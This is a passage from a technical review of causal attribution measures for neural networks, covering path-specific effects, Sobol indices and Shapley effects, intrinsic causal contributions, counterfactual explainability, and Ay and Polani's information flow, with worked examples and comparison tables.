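Four paths that can each be on or off give 16 average outputs. We can switch the paths on one at a time in any of 24 orders, and the effect we assign to a path depends on which paths are already on. With one mediator there are only two orders, which correspond to the two conventions for the indirect effect. Three mediators that each feed all the later ones create 8 paths and 40,320 orders. We don't have to choose an order if we give each interaction its own term, as the three-part decomposition does, but the number of terms grows from 3 with one mediator to 15 with two and 255 with three.

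In practice, researchers merge some paths and estimate their combined effect. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, split the total effect into three: the direct effect, the effect through the second mediator alone, and the effect through all paths that include the first mediator. They also treat both mediators as a single block, which leaves one direct and one indirect effect. A whole layer of a network can be grouped the same way, but this doesn't show which unit in the layer matters.

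### Path effects that data cannot identify

An effect is identifiable if the data determine its value. Pearl found that the effect along the path X → M₁ → M₂ → Y can be unidentifiable even when all the noise terms are independent, and he left open which path-specific effects are identifiable. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives graphical conditions for when experiments can identify path-specific effects.

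To isolate the effect along the path through both mediators, we need M₁ to act on M₂ as though X were 1 and on Y as though X were 0. A variable that has to take two values at once in this way is called a recanting witness. Computing the average effect requires the joint distribution of M₁(0) and M₁(1), but we cannot observe both in the same individual in any experiment. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that, in such cases, two models can agree on the result of every observation and intervention and still disagree on the path effect.

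Two models can give the same results in every experiment on X, M₁ and M₂ but differ in the effect along a path. Let U be a fair coin flip, let M₂ copy M₁, and let Y be 1 if M₁ and M₂ differ and 0 otherwise. In the first model, M₁ = U, and X has no effect on it. In the second, M₁ = U when X = 0 and the opposite of U when X = 1. M₁ is a fair coin in both models whatever X is, so these experiments can't distinguish them. But if M₂ receives M₁(1) while Y receives M₁(0), then Y, and therefore the effect along the path X → M₁ → M₂ → Y, is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

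Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, explain which effects can be identified from data when there are two ordered mediators, M₁ and then M₂. If the noise terms are independent, the direct effect and the effect through M₂ alone can be identified. The two effects that pass through M₁ generally cannot be identified separately, but their sum can.

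The problem doesn't arise in a neural network because we know its functions. We can run the same input twice, once with X = 0 and once with X = 1, keep any random draws the same, and store both values of M₁. Sending one value to M₂ and the other to Y gives the exact path effect for that input. The effect is well defined, but it may not be informative about normal operation because the calculation puts the network in a state that no single input produces.

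When data can't identify a path effect, statisticians can replace the missing value with a random draw from its distribution, which they call a recanting twin. The resulting effect equals the original if the output is linear in the mediators and contains no interaction between them. Le and colleagues compared the two effects in 320 simulated settings without those restrictions. The effects differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. These rates depended heavily on the correlation between M₁(0) and M₁(1), which can't be observed. Experiments on networks can also mislead in this way if they fill in activations from a randomly chosen input instead of the matching one, because this discards the same correlation.

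### Adding causal links between inputs

So far the mediator has been part of the model, but one input may affect another only in the outside world. The network then has no connection that represents the indirect effect. Reddy and colleagues connect the input neurons to one another according to a known causal graph, and each feature with causes among the other inputs gets a small learned function that computes it from those causes. In their example, the network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Fairness might require that status have no direct effect on the prediction, while its effect through education and job role could be acceptable.

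Each epoch (one pass through the data) has two training phases. In the first, the links between input features stay frozen while the rest of the network learns to predict the output from the real feature values. In the second, the network takes only the features without causes from the data, computes the others through the links in causal order, and makes its prediction from the computed values. This phase updates all the weights, and its loss includes a penalty for the squared difference between computed and real feature values. Without this penalty, the links could learn whatever values helped the prediction instead of how the features affect one another.

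To measure an effect after training, the method sets a feature to a value, computes its children (the features it directly affects) through the links, and estimates the average output with the Taylor approximation from the 2019 method. For the direct effect, it keeps the children at their baseline values. For the indirect effect, it keeps the feature at baseline and changes its children, which gives the pure indirect effect. Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the two, but this is correct only when there is no mediated interaction. The method also requires that no hidden variable affects several of the features.

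They compared it with integrated gradients, the 2019 method, a training method by Kancheti and colleagues that steers a network toward known causal effects, and causal Shapley values. Of these, only causal Shapley values account for indirect effects.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a result among its contributors. For a prediction, we set the features to their actual values one at a time, record how much each step changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, set the features by intervention, so features downstream respond. Each step then has a direct part, the change while the other features keep their previous distribution, and an indirect part, the further change once they respond. Reddy and colleagues object that a feature's causal Shapley value is not its causal effect, because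 most steps also intervene on other features. Suppose education is 0 or 1 with equal probability, income always equals education, and a credit score equals income. For an applicant with both at 1, setting education first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, entirely indirectly. Setting it after income changes nothing. Education's causal Shapley value is therefore 0.25, half of its causal effect relative to the average, and income receives the other 0.25. Causal Shapley values are meant to divide credit for one prediction, and comparing them with causal effects doesn't test how well they do that.

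The comparison used a synthetic dataset with known equations, fuel consumption data for 392 cars, a standard simulated lung cancer dataset and measurements of 11 proteins. No one knows the true causal graph for the cars, so Reddy and colleagues drew one from domain knowledge and asked GPT-3.5 to check each arrow. The table gives the average root-mean-square error of the estimated total effects:

| Method | Synthetic | Cars | Lung cancer | Proteins |
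|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| 2019 method | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Kancheti and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.05 |
| Links between inputs | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The network with links had the lowest error every time, but on the lung cancer data its lead over causal Shapley values was only 0.02, while the reported spread of its error was 0.33. Removing the links on the synthetic data doubled the error for the feature at the top of the causal graph, from 0.04 to 0.08, and left the error unchanged for the feature with no children. This supports the explanation that the links cause the improvement. The network with links predicted about as accurately as an ordinary network on the two classification tasks, but its prediction error on the car data was higher, at 0.013 compared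 with 0.008.

These results test only total effects, and a network can have the correct total effect but divide it incorrectly between direct and indirect effects. Reddy and colleagues could check the indirect effects only on the synthetic data, where their method performed about as well as causal Shapley values. Its root-mean-square error was slightly lower (1.67 against 1.72), but its Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two curves, was slightly worse (2.86 against 2.80). The top feature in that dataset affects the output only through other features, so its indirect effect equals its total effect. Yet the reported error is 0.04 for its total effect and 3.09 for its indirect effect. The paper doesn't explain this gap. The two tables may use different scales, or the network may have learned a false direct effect that offsets an error in the indirect one.

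The synthetic equations also omit the hardest case, mediated interaction. The output is X³ + log(Z²) plus noise, where Z affects X. The contributions of X and Z add, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total, as the paper assumes.

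## What does a share of output variance say about causal influence?

Average causal effects and path effects compare means, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Some variance-based measures avoid this by squaring the changes before averaging them. These measures come from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain input of a model contributes to the uncertainty in its output. The result is the percentage of the output's variance that an input accounts for, such as 30%.

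### Splitting the variance

For an output Y and an input X, we can write the deviation of Y from its mean as

Y − E[Y] = (E[Y | X] − E[Y]) + (Y − E[Y | X]).

The first bracket is the gap between the average output at this value of X and the overall average, and the second is whatever X leaves unexplained. Now square both sides and take the average. At any given value of X, the first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero, so their product disappears. This leaves the law of total variance:

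Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

If X is independent of the other inputs, observing X = x and setting X = x give the same average output. Var(E[Y | X]) then measures how much the average output varies when we set X to different values drawn from its distribution.

The Hoeffding decomposition, also called functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), extends this to several inputs. If the inputs are independent, we can write the model's function as

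f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …,

ending with a term that involves every input. Here f₀ is the overall mean. The main effect fᵢ is the average output at a given value of Xᵢ, minus f₀. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, minus f₀ and both main effects. Every term after f₀ averages to zero, and so does the product of any two different terms.

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) uses this to split the variance in four steps: square both sides, subtract f₀², take expectations, and rewrite each remaining square as a variance. The output's variance therefore equals the sum of the variances of the individual terms.

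### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

The first-order Sobol index of an input is the variance of its main effect divided by the output's variance, Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y). The total Sobol index adds every interaction that involves the input. It equals the average share of the output's variance that remains when we know all the other inputs.

Suppose A, B and C are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

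Y = 5A + 3B + 4BC.

The three terms have variances of 25, 9 and 16, which sum to 50. A alone accounts for 50% of the variance, B alone for 18%, and the interaction between B and C for 32%.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| C | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 0.68 | 1.32 | 1 |

The first-order indices leave out the interaction, and the total indices count it twice. Shapley effects divide it among the inputs so that the shares sum to one. Like the causal Shapley values in the previous section, they average over every order of revealing the inputs, but they measure how much each input adds to the explained variance instead of how much it changes one prediction. An interaction's variance is explained only once we have revealed all its inputs. Each of these inputs is equally likely to be revealed last,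 so they share that variance equally.

We can also compute the total index from an experiment. We run the model on a random input, draw a new value for one feature while leaving the others alone, and run it again. The total index is half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance. In the example, redrawing C leaves Y unchanged half the time and moves it up or down by 8 the other half. The average squared change is therefore 32, and half of that is 16, which is 32% of the variance.

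Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give a mathematical reason for using variance. They list several properties that a measure of explained variation should have, such as continuity and additivity for sums of independent variables, and prove that only the total Sobol index has all of them, up to a constant factor. The argument will persuade only readers who want shares to add up in this way.

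*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel et al., 2021) was an early use of Sobol indices to attribute an image classifier's output to regions of the image. The method perturbs the image with random masks and measures how the output varies. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, but an experimenter can mask regions independently of one another. The indices then describe the classifier's response to masked images, which may differ from its response to ordinary ones.

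### Nonlinear effects, interactions and changes in spread

To compute an input's first-order Sobol index, we take the mean output at each value of the input, then divide the variance of those means by the total output variance. The curve of those means can have any shape. If Y = X², for example, X accounts for all the variance in Y and has a first-order index of 1. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues rejected the analysis of variance partly because, in their account, it captures only relations between variances, but that description doesn't fit Sobol indices.

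The first-order index misses effects that average to zero. In the data that Goldstein and colleagues simulated, X₂ has a first-order index of zero because its average curve is flat, but its total index is above 0.99 if we ignore the added noise.

First-order indices also miss an input that changes only the output's spread, as C does in the example above. When C = 1, Y = 5A + 7B, with variance 74. When C = −1, Y = 5A − B, with variance 26. The mean of Y is zero in both cases, so C has a first-order index of zero. Its total index is 0.32, because the total index includes the change in spread as an interaction.

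This requires every source of randomness to count as an input. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) studies noisy data and defines the indices for the average output given the recorded inputs. If B were unrecorded noise in the example, that average would be 5A, and C would have a total index of zero even though it changed the output's spread.

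A deterministic network has no unrecorded noise if we include all its inputs. If those inputs are also independent, the total index of an input is zero only when changing that input never changes the output, apart from cases of probability zero. The latent factors that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use are independent, and the index includes a factor's influence on the classifier through the image because it covers every intermediate step. A total index for a class score would therefore have met both of their requirements for a measure.

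A variance share has no sign, and an effect twice as large as another receives four times the share. Francom and Nachtsheim also point out that variance doesn't capture the higher moments of the output, which describe features such as how heavy its tails are. If an input matters mainly because it occasionally causes an extreme output, its variance share may not indicate the size of the risk.

### Dependent inputs

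When inputs are dependent, the terms of the decomposition are no longer unique. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the functions 2X₁, 2X₂ and X₁ + X₂ always give the same output but depend on different inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for dependent inputs, a Sobol index no longer gives the percentage of variance that an input explains.

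When inputs are correlated, we can still compute the first-order and total indices, but their meaning changes. Cho and Joseph give the example Y = X₁ + X₂ with perfectly correlated inputs. Each input has a first-order index of 1, because it predicts the output exactly on its own, and a total index of 0, because it adds nothing once we know the other input. The total index then measures how much prediction worsens when we remove an input, so a redundant input can have a total index of 0 even if the model relies on it.

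Shapley effects work better here because they remain non-negative and sum to one, and each input receives 0.5. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares them with a method that reports Sobol indices both with and without the part an input shares with others.

Shapley effects can give credit to an input the function never uses. Let Y = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If we reveal X₁ first, X₂ adds nothing. If we reveal X₂ first, it explains ρ² of the variance. X₂ receives the average of the two, ρ²/2, which is about 40% of the credit when ρ = 0.9. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this "Shapley's joke".

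Proportional marginal effects are that paper's remedy. They also average over orders, but they weight the orders unequally, using the total indices, so that an input with a total index of zero has a share of zero. Cho and Joseph consider Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 0.20, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

Whether an unused input should get credit depends on why the inputs are correlated. In the earlier credit example, education affects the score only through income. A measure of the model's function should give education nothing, while a measure of its influence in the world should give it something. If the correlation came from a common cause instead, both measures should give education nothing. Proportional marginal effects give it zero in both cases, while the Shapley effect gives it ρ²/2 in both because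 it is calculated only from the joint distribution of the inputs and the output.

Gao and Zhao show that the joint distribution does not always determine causal influence. Let three variables each be +1 or −1, with any two of them independent but the product of all three always 1. If Y = W₂, then Y also equals W₁W₃. The total index of W₁ is 0 if the inputs are W₁ and W₂, but 1 if they are W₁ and W₃. No amount of data from this distribution can tell these descriptions apart, although they imply different effects of changing W₁. For a network, we can tell which description is right by checking which inputs the function uses.

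### Does a share of variance measure a cause?

Biologists debated this question long before it arose for neural networks. Their debate concerned heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait that is due to genetic variation. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that such a proportion describes one population in one range of environments and doesn't separate the causes of the trait. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), Robert Northcott concluded that analysis of variance (ANOVA) is unsuitable for measuring causal strength.

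The example Y = 5A + 3B + 4BC illustrates the objection. Suppose C is now +1 in 99% of cases instead of half. The function is the same, so switching C from +1 to −1 still changes the contribution of B from 7B to −B. But the total index of C falls from 0.32 to less than 0.01, while the first-order index of B rises from 0.18 to 0.65. A cause that never varies has a share of zero, even if changing it would have a large effect.

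Interactions present a separate difficulty. Lewontin compared them to a wall built by two men, one mixing the mortar and the other laying the bricks. It makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built, or how much of the term 4BC is due to B and how much to C. Shapley effects assign half to each, but this is a convention, and nothing in the function makes half the correct amount.

One reply is that a variance share can be causal if we define it by an experiment. Gao and Zhao attribute part of the confusion about heritability to estimates that model only statistical associations. They propose a thought experiment in which a person has a hypothetical twin with a fresh draw of genes and the same environment. Heritability is half the variance of the difference between the two people's trait values, divided by the variance of the trait. This is the redrawing experiment for the total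 Sobol index, and it removes confounding if genes and environment are causally independent. But the result still depends on the population from which we draw the genes.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to want that dependence. In one example, the driver of a bank's cash van could steal the money, so in one sense the driver has a large influence on the bank's revenue. But an economic analysis of the revenue would mention this only if such thefts had a significant probability. The paper also distinguishes a train's average delay, which indicates a flaw in the schedule, from the variation in its delay, which indicates problems in running the train.

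These replies defend variance shares as answers to the narrower question of which causes account for the variation that actually occurs. For a neural network, that means variation over the chosen input distribution. A feature's small share on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker or a change in the population pushed the feature outside its usual range.

### Crediting each variable with its own noise

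Sobol indices require independent inputs, but variables in a causal chain depend on one another. Janzing and colleagues deal with this by measuring the contributions of noise terms instead of the variables themselves. They assume that each variable has its own independent noise term. Substituting the model's equations into one another expresses the outcome as a function of noise alone:

Y = F(N₁, …, Nₙ).

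The intrinsic causal contribution of a variable Xⱼ is the reduction in uncertainty about Y when we learn the noise Nⱼ:

ICC(Xⱼ → Y | T) = ψ(Y | N_T) − ψ(Y | N_T, Nⱼ).

Here T is the set of variables whose noise we already know, and ψ measures uncertainty, as either variance or entropy. Because the result depends on T, Janzing and colleagues average it over the choices of T with Shapley's formula. The contributions, including the one from the outcome's own noise, then sum to the outcome's total uncertainty.

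In the paper's main example, a delayed train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution is the part of C's delay that comes from the delay B itself added, not the delay it inherited from A. A different calculation would give how late C would have been if B had arrived on time.

The difference is greatest in a chain X → M → Y with exact copying:

X = N_X, M = X, Y = M.

Suppose X = N_X, M = X and Y = M, where N_X is noise. Substitution gives Y = N_X, so learning N_X removes all uncertainty about Y. X's intrinsic contribution is therefore 100%, and M's is zero because M adds no variation of its own. Yet M has a large causal effect on Y, since forcing M to a new value changes Y by the same amount. If M instead adds independent noise, so that M = X + N_M, and the variances of X and N_M are 3 and 1, then M's intrinsic contribution is 25%.

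Replacing the noise terms with ordinary interventions on X and M would give a different result. A Shapley average over such interventions splits the credit for exact copying equally between X and M, because setting M first also removes all uncertainty about Y.

Janzing and colleagues describe an intervention on a variable that is equivalent to intervening on its noise, which is often unobservable. We observe the values of the variable's direct causes, draw a new noise value at random, and set the variable to the value its equation gives for those causes and that noise. This leaves the joint distribution of the variables unchanged, whereas an ordinary intervention disconnects the variable from its causes.

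The measure depends on which variables the model includes. If we leave X out of the copying chain, M becomes the starting point and gets all the credit. Janzing and colleagues consider this appropriate because someone who doesn't know that a document has earlier authors will credit the last one with everything. The measure also depends on the model's equations, since two models can produce identical data but different contributions, as their exclusive-or example shows. They defend this dependence with the example of an encrypted text, which clearly received a contribution from the original even though the two look unrelated without the key.

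In a trained network the equations are known, which removes the second problem, but the hidden units in an ordinary network have no noise of their own. If we treat the inputs as the sources of variation, every hidden unit, like M, has an intrinsic contribution of zero. The measure therefore can't show which hidden units a network relies on.

### Intrinsic contributions of a network's inputs

For this reason, *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, by Saha, Rathore and colleagues, applies the method only to a network's input features. It treats the network as one function from features to output, ignoring the individual hidden units. It also adds a causal model of the features, in which one feature's variation can come partly from another.

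*Causal Explanations in Deep Learning Systems* (Rathore, 2025) illustrates the purpose of intrinsic contribution with an example about athletes. Genetic predisposition affects how intensively someone trains, and both affect performance. The intrinsic contribution of training covers only the variation in training that genetics does not explain.

The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes. A causal normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, learns to turn independent noise terms into feature values in causal order. To estimate how much of the output's variance a set of noise terms explains, the method draws pairs of noise vectors that agree on those terms and differ on the rest. It uses the flow to turn both vectors into features, runs the network being studied on them and compares the outputs.

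Saha and colleagues average over orders in two ways, either over all orders, as Shapley does, or only over causal orders, in which every feature comes after its causes. In a causal order, knowing the earlier noise terms is equivalent to knowing the earlier features, so the contributions can be computed without a flow. However, the algorithm printed for the causal-order version combines feature values from different rows of the dataset, which discards the correlations between those features. It therefore estimates the required quantity correctly only if the features it recombines are independent.

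They also prove that when the features are independent, a feature's intrinsic contribution is

ICC(Xⱼ) = Σ S_T / |T|,

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain feature j. S_T is the share of variance due to the term of the Hoeffding decomposition for that set, and |T| is the number of features in it. Each feature gets its main effect plus an equal part of every interaction, so the intrinsic contribution is the Shapley effect. Anything the new measure adds must therefore come from the causal model of the features, and an error in that model will distort the result.

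The experiments used three-layer networks with ReLU units on three datasets: 1,000 samples from the synthetic equations of Reddy and colleagues, the car data from the same study, and COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants. There is no true attribution to compare with, so Saha and colleagues tested the rankings instead. They kept the features that a method ranked highest, set the others to zero and measured the change in the network's output. A smaller change is better, because it indicates that the discarded features mattered little. The table shows the changes, summed over the number of features kept and multiplied by ten:

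| Method | Synthetic | Cars | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic contribution, causal orders | 1.9 | 2.52 | 5.18 |
| Intrinsic contribution, all orders | 1.9 | 2.52 | 5.17 |
| Permutation importance | 1.9 | 2.76 | 5.48 |
| LIME | 1.9 | 2.72 | 6.06 |
| SHAP | 1.9 | 2.78 | 8.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.9 | 2.84 | 5.73 |

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values. LIME approximates the network with a simpler model around each prediction, and SHAP computes Shapley values for individual predictions. The intrinsic contributions scored lowest on the two real datasets, by about 7% on the car data and 6% on COMPAS. On the synthetic data, eight of the nine methods tied.

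These results are weak evidence for the measure. The score depends only on how a method ranks the features, so it can't show whether the percentages are right. Setting a feature to zero leaves all the other features unchanged, so the test covers only the feature's direct effect on the network. Intrinsic contributions are supposed to include effects that pass through other features, so a method that measured them correctly could score lower for ranking an upstream cause highly.

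The interpretation of the synthetic data has a similar problem. One feature, W, affects the true outcome only through the other two features, and Saha and colleagues write that its negligible attribution is expected. But neither of the other features causes W, so none of its variation comes from them. By the definition, W should receive credit for whatever part of its variation reaches the output through the other features. Negligible credit is correct only if that part is small, and they don't report checking whether it is.

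On COMPAS, the version with causal orders ranked recidivism as the most important feature, and the version with all orders ranked it second. Most other methods assigned it little importance and ranked the number of prior offenses higher. Saha and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on single features. The F₁ scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.8972 for age, 0.8964 for recidivism and 0.8912 for prior offenses. Recidivism is therefore a useful predictor, but the scores are too close to show which feature the original network relies on most.

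The paper also suggests that doctors could use the measure to find treatments with intrinsic benefits. But a share of variance has no sign, so a harmful treatment can have a large intrinsic contribution. And if doctors assigned a treatment strictly according to the severity of the illness, the treatment would add no variation of its own, so its intrinsic contribution would be zero even if it cured everyone.

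### Counterfactual explainability

Gao and Zhao also replace dependent variables with independent noise, but they extend the total Sobol index instead of dividing the variance with Shapley's formula. They redraw a variable's own noise, keep all other noise terms the same and let everything downstream change. The variable's counterfactual explainability is half the average squared change in the outcome, divided by the outcome's variance. If the inputs are causally independent and the outcome is a deterministic function of them, this equals the total Sobol index.

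The motivating example for the measure is two identical videos on an online platform, where the second is an unauthorized copy of the first. In the causal model, the first video produced the second, so the original receives all the credit and the copy none. Without that model, an equal split might seem sensible from the data. Giving the original full credit agrees with intrinsic causal contributions, where the copy is in the position of M.

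Variance-based intrinsic contributions and counterfactual explainability differ when inputs interact. For Y = 5A + 3B + 4BC, the intrinsic contributions of A, B and C are their Shapley effects, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16. Counterfactual explainability gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0.32, plus a separate share of 0.32 for the interaction between B and C. The separate share avoids dividing the interaction arbitrarily between B and C, but the individual shares no longer sum to one.

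Shapley-based contributions and counterfactual explainability can also respond differently to the level of detail in a model. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, M equals X times an independent random sign, and Y equals M times another. All of Y's variance comes from a single interaction of three noise terms, so X's Shapley-based contribution is 1/3. If we leave M out and treat both random signs as part of Y's noise, there are only two terms, and X's contribution rises to 1/2. X's counterfactual explainability is 1 in both models. Gao and Zhao prove more generally that adding intermediate variables to a causal graph does not change an input's counterfactual explainability, as long as the input still has no causes in the larger graph.

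Like intrinsic contributions, the shares depend on the causal graph even when the data are the same. Let W₁ and W₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Y = W₁W₂. If neither affects the other, both have a share of 1, and so does their interaction. Now suppose W₂ = W₁E, where E is a random sign. W₁ and W₂ are still statistically independent, but Y = W₁²E = E, so W₁ has a share of 0 and W₂ has a share of 1. Changing W₁ has no total effect on Y in this model, because its effect through W₂ exactly cancels its direct effect. Neither measure reveals the two strong paths, since both combine all paths before computing the variance.

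Gao and Zhao apply counterfactual explainability to a small network with three inputs and two hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs and adds noise. They compute the shares with the original noise and again with the hidden units' noise reduced to one-sixth of its size. The hidden units have nonzero shares only because of this noise, and their shares approach zero as the noise does. Counterfactual explainability is therefore no better suited than intrinsic contributions to finding the important units in an ordinary deterministic network.

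When the equations are unknown, data generally determine the shares only to within a range, because the calculation compares outcomes for the same individual under different conditions. Gao and Zhao obtain a single value by assuming that an individual who ranks high under one setting of the causes also ranks high under every other. The normalizing flows of Saha and colleagues rely on a similar restriction, that each feature increases with its own noise. For a network, these assumptions are about how its inputs are related in the outside world, so inspecting the weights cannot confirm them.

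## What does information flow between nodes measure?

Information flow measures how many bits a unit's value provides about the output when an experimenter sets that unit to random values. If X is a fair coin flip, M copies X and Y copies M, the flow from M to Y is 1 bit, the same as the flow from X to Y. Intrinsic contributions and counterfactual explainability both give a noiseless hidden unit such as M a share of zero, because it adds no variation of its own.

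Ay and Polani circulated the definition in a 2006 preprint and published it in 2008. They compare the problem to tracking water in a river, where hydrologists add a dye that does not occur naturally and look for it downstream. For information, the dye would be noise independent of the rest of the system. But amounts of information do not add up the way amounts of water do, so injecting a little noise does not directly reveal the flow in the undisturbed system. They therefore calculate the flow from the causal model.

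### From causal independence to bits

Two variables are statistically independent if observing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Ay and Polani replace observing with setting. Y is causally independent of X if, for every value x,

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)),

where do(x) is short for do(X = x). The left side is the probability of the output y when an experimenter sets X to x. The right side is the probability of y when the experimenter picks the value at random, as often as X normally takes it. If the two sides always agree, setting X has no effect on the distribution of Y. Unlike statistical independence, this relation has a direction. It also covers values that X never takes in normal operation, because the model's equations give an output for those too.

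Information flow measures the departure from this condition:

I(X → Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ].

For a single value x, the sum over y is the relative entropy between the output's distribution under do(x) and its distribution when X is set at random. Schamberg and colleagues call this the specific total effect of x. The sum over x then averages these effects, weighting each by how often its x normally occurs.

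The information flow is also a mutual information. Suppose we draw x from p(x), independently of everything else, set X to x and record y. The pair (x, y) has probability p(x) p(y | do(x)), and the probability of y alone is the denominator in the formula above. That formula is the mutual information between x and y, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of y given x to the probability of y alone. A channel, in Shannon's terms, is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Janzing and colleagues describe the flow as the mutual information of the channel from x to the distribution of Y under do(x), when the input has the distribution of X.

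We can measure the information flow from a unit X to a network's output by running the network on a random input, overwriting X with the value it had on another randomly chosen input, and recording that value and the output. The flow is the mutual information between the inserted values and the outputs.

Like any mutual information, the flow is never negative, and it cannot exceed the entropy of X. We can also write it as a difference of entropies:

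I(X → Y) = H(Y*) − Σ_x p(x) H(Y | do(x)),

where Y* is the output when the experimenter sets X at random. In the small network with the skip connection, X is a fair bit, M = max(0, 2X − 1) and Y = X + M. Setting M to 0 leaves Y at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and setting it to 1 leaves Y at 1 or 2, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains either way. Under a random setting, Y is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The flow from M to Y is therefore 0.5 bits. The ordinary mutual information between M and Y is 1 bit, because part of their dependence comes from X.

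The first entropy in the difference must be that of Y*, not that of the output in the intact network. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) studies a measure that starts from the intact network instead. This measure, causal information gain, is the amount by which intervening on X reduces the original uncertainty about Y. It is zero for M in the small network, because Y has an entropy of 1 bit both before and after the intervention. The gain can be negative, because an intervention can break a dependence that kept the output predictable.

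Information flow is positive whenever two values of X that both occur lead to different distributions of Y. The distributions can differ in mean, spread or any other feature. In the earlier example, Y is always 0 when X₂ = 0 and equally likely to be 5 or −5 when X₂ = 1. The average causal effect is zero, but if X₂ is a fair bit, the flow is 1 bit, because we can tell from Y which value we set. In this sense, information flow meets the requirement to capture functional dependencies completely. However, it doesn't measure the direction or size of the effect. If Y were 0.001 or −0.001 instead of 5 or −5, the flow would still be 1 bit.

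### Holding other nodes fixed

Ay and Polani also define the flow from X to Y while an experimenter holds a set of other nodes S fixed. They call this imposing S:

I(X → Y | do(S)) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_x p(x | do(s)) Σ_y p(y | do(x), do(s)) log [ p(y | do(x), do(s)) / Σ_x′ p(x′ | do(s)) p(y | do(x′), do(s)) ].

For each value s, we set S to s, draw X from the distribution it has under that intervention, and calculate the flow from X to Y. We then average the results, weighting each by how often S takes that value in the intact network. The average is the total flow if S is empty, and only the flow along the direct arrow from X to Y if S contains every other node. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes that a smaller set also isolates the direct flow if it blocks every indirect directed path.

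With M fixed in the small network, Y equals X plus a constant, so X can be recovered from Y and the imposed flow is 1 bit. Fixing M doesn't change the distribution of X, because M comes after X. Fixing a node that comes before X can restrict the values of X, and if that node determines X completely, the imposed flow is zero regardless of how X affects Y. Janzing and colleagues give this as one of their objections to using imposed flow as the strength of an arrow.

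### Paths and layers

If the flow from X to Y is positive while we hold S fixed, the network contains a directed path from X to Y that avoids S. Ay and Polani prove this by showing that the flow is zero when no such path exists. Fixing S replaces its equations with constants, so changing X can affect only the nodes that directed paths from X reach without passing through S. Y is not one of them, so its distribution is the same for every value of X.

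The reverse does not hold for every network, because the functions in a particular network may ignore the signal or cancel it even when a path avoids S. Ay and Polani show that, when such a path exists, some choice of functions makes Y depend on X, for example if each node on the path copies the one before it.

The same result implies that, in a network where each layer receives input only from the one before it, fixing all the activations in an intermediate layer stops all flow from earlier layers to later ones, because every directed path between them passes through that layer. If we fix only some of the layer's activations, some flow generally remains.

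A skip connection can carry a signal past the fixed layer. The preprint avoids exceptions to its theorem by defining a node's layer as its distance from the nearest starting node of the graph, so a skip connection moves the node that receives it to an earlier layer. In the small network, X is the first layer, and M and Y are both in the second because each has an arrow from X. The theorem holds for these layers, but they don't match the ones an engineer would draw. In a transformer, information can still flow through the residual stream when the output of every attention head in a layer is fixed. To stop all flow from earlier layers, we would have to fix the residual stream at every word position.

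### The diamond

Ay and Polani's main example has four binary nodes:

```
      ┌──► X ──┐
W ────┤        ├──► Z
      └──► Y ──┘
```

W is a fair coin flip, X and Y both copy it, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y. Since X and Y always agree, Z is always 0. Correlation and causation give different results for this network, in bits:

| Nodes | Mutual information | Information flow |
|---|---|---|
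| X and Y | 1 | 0 |
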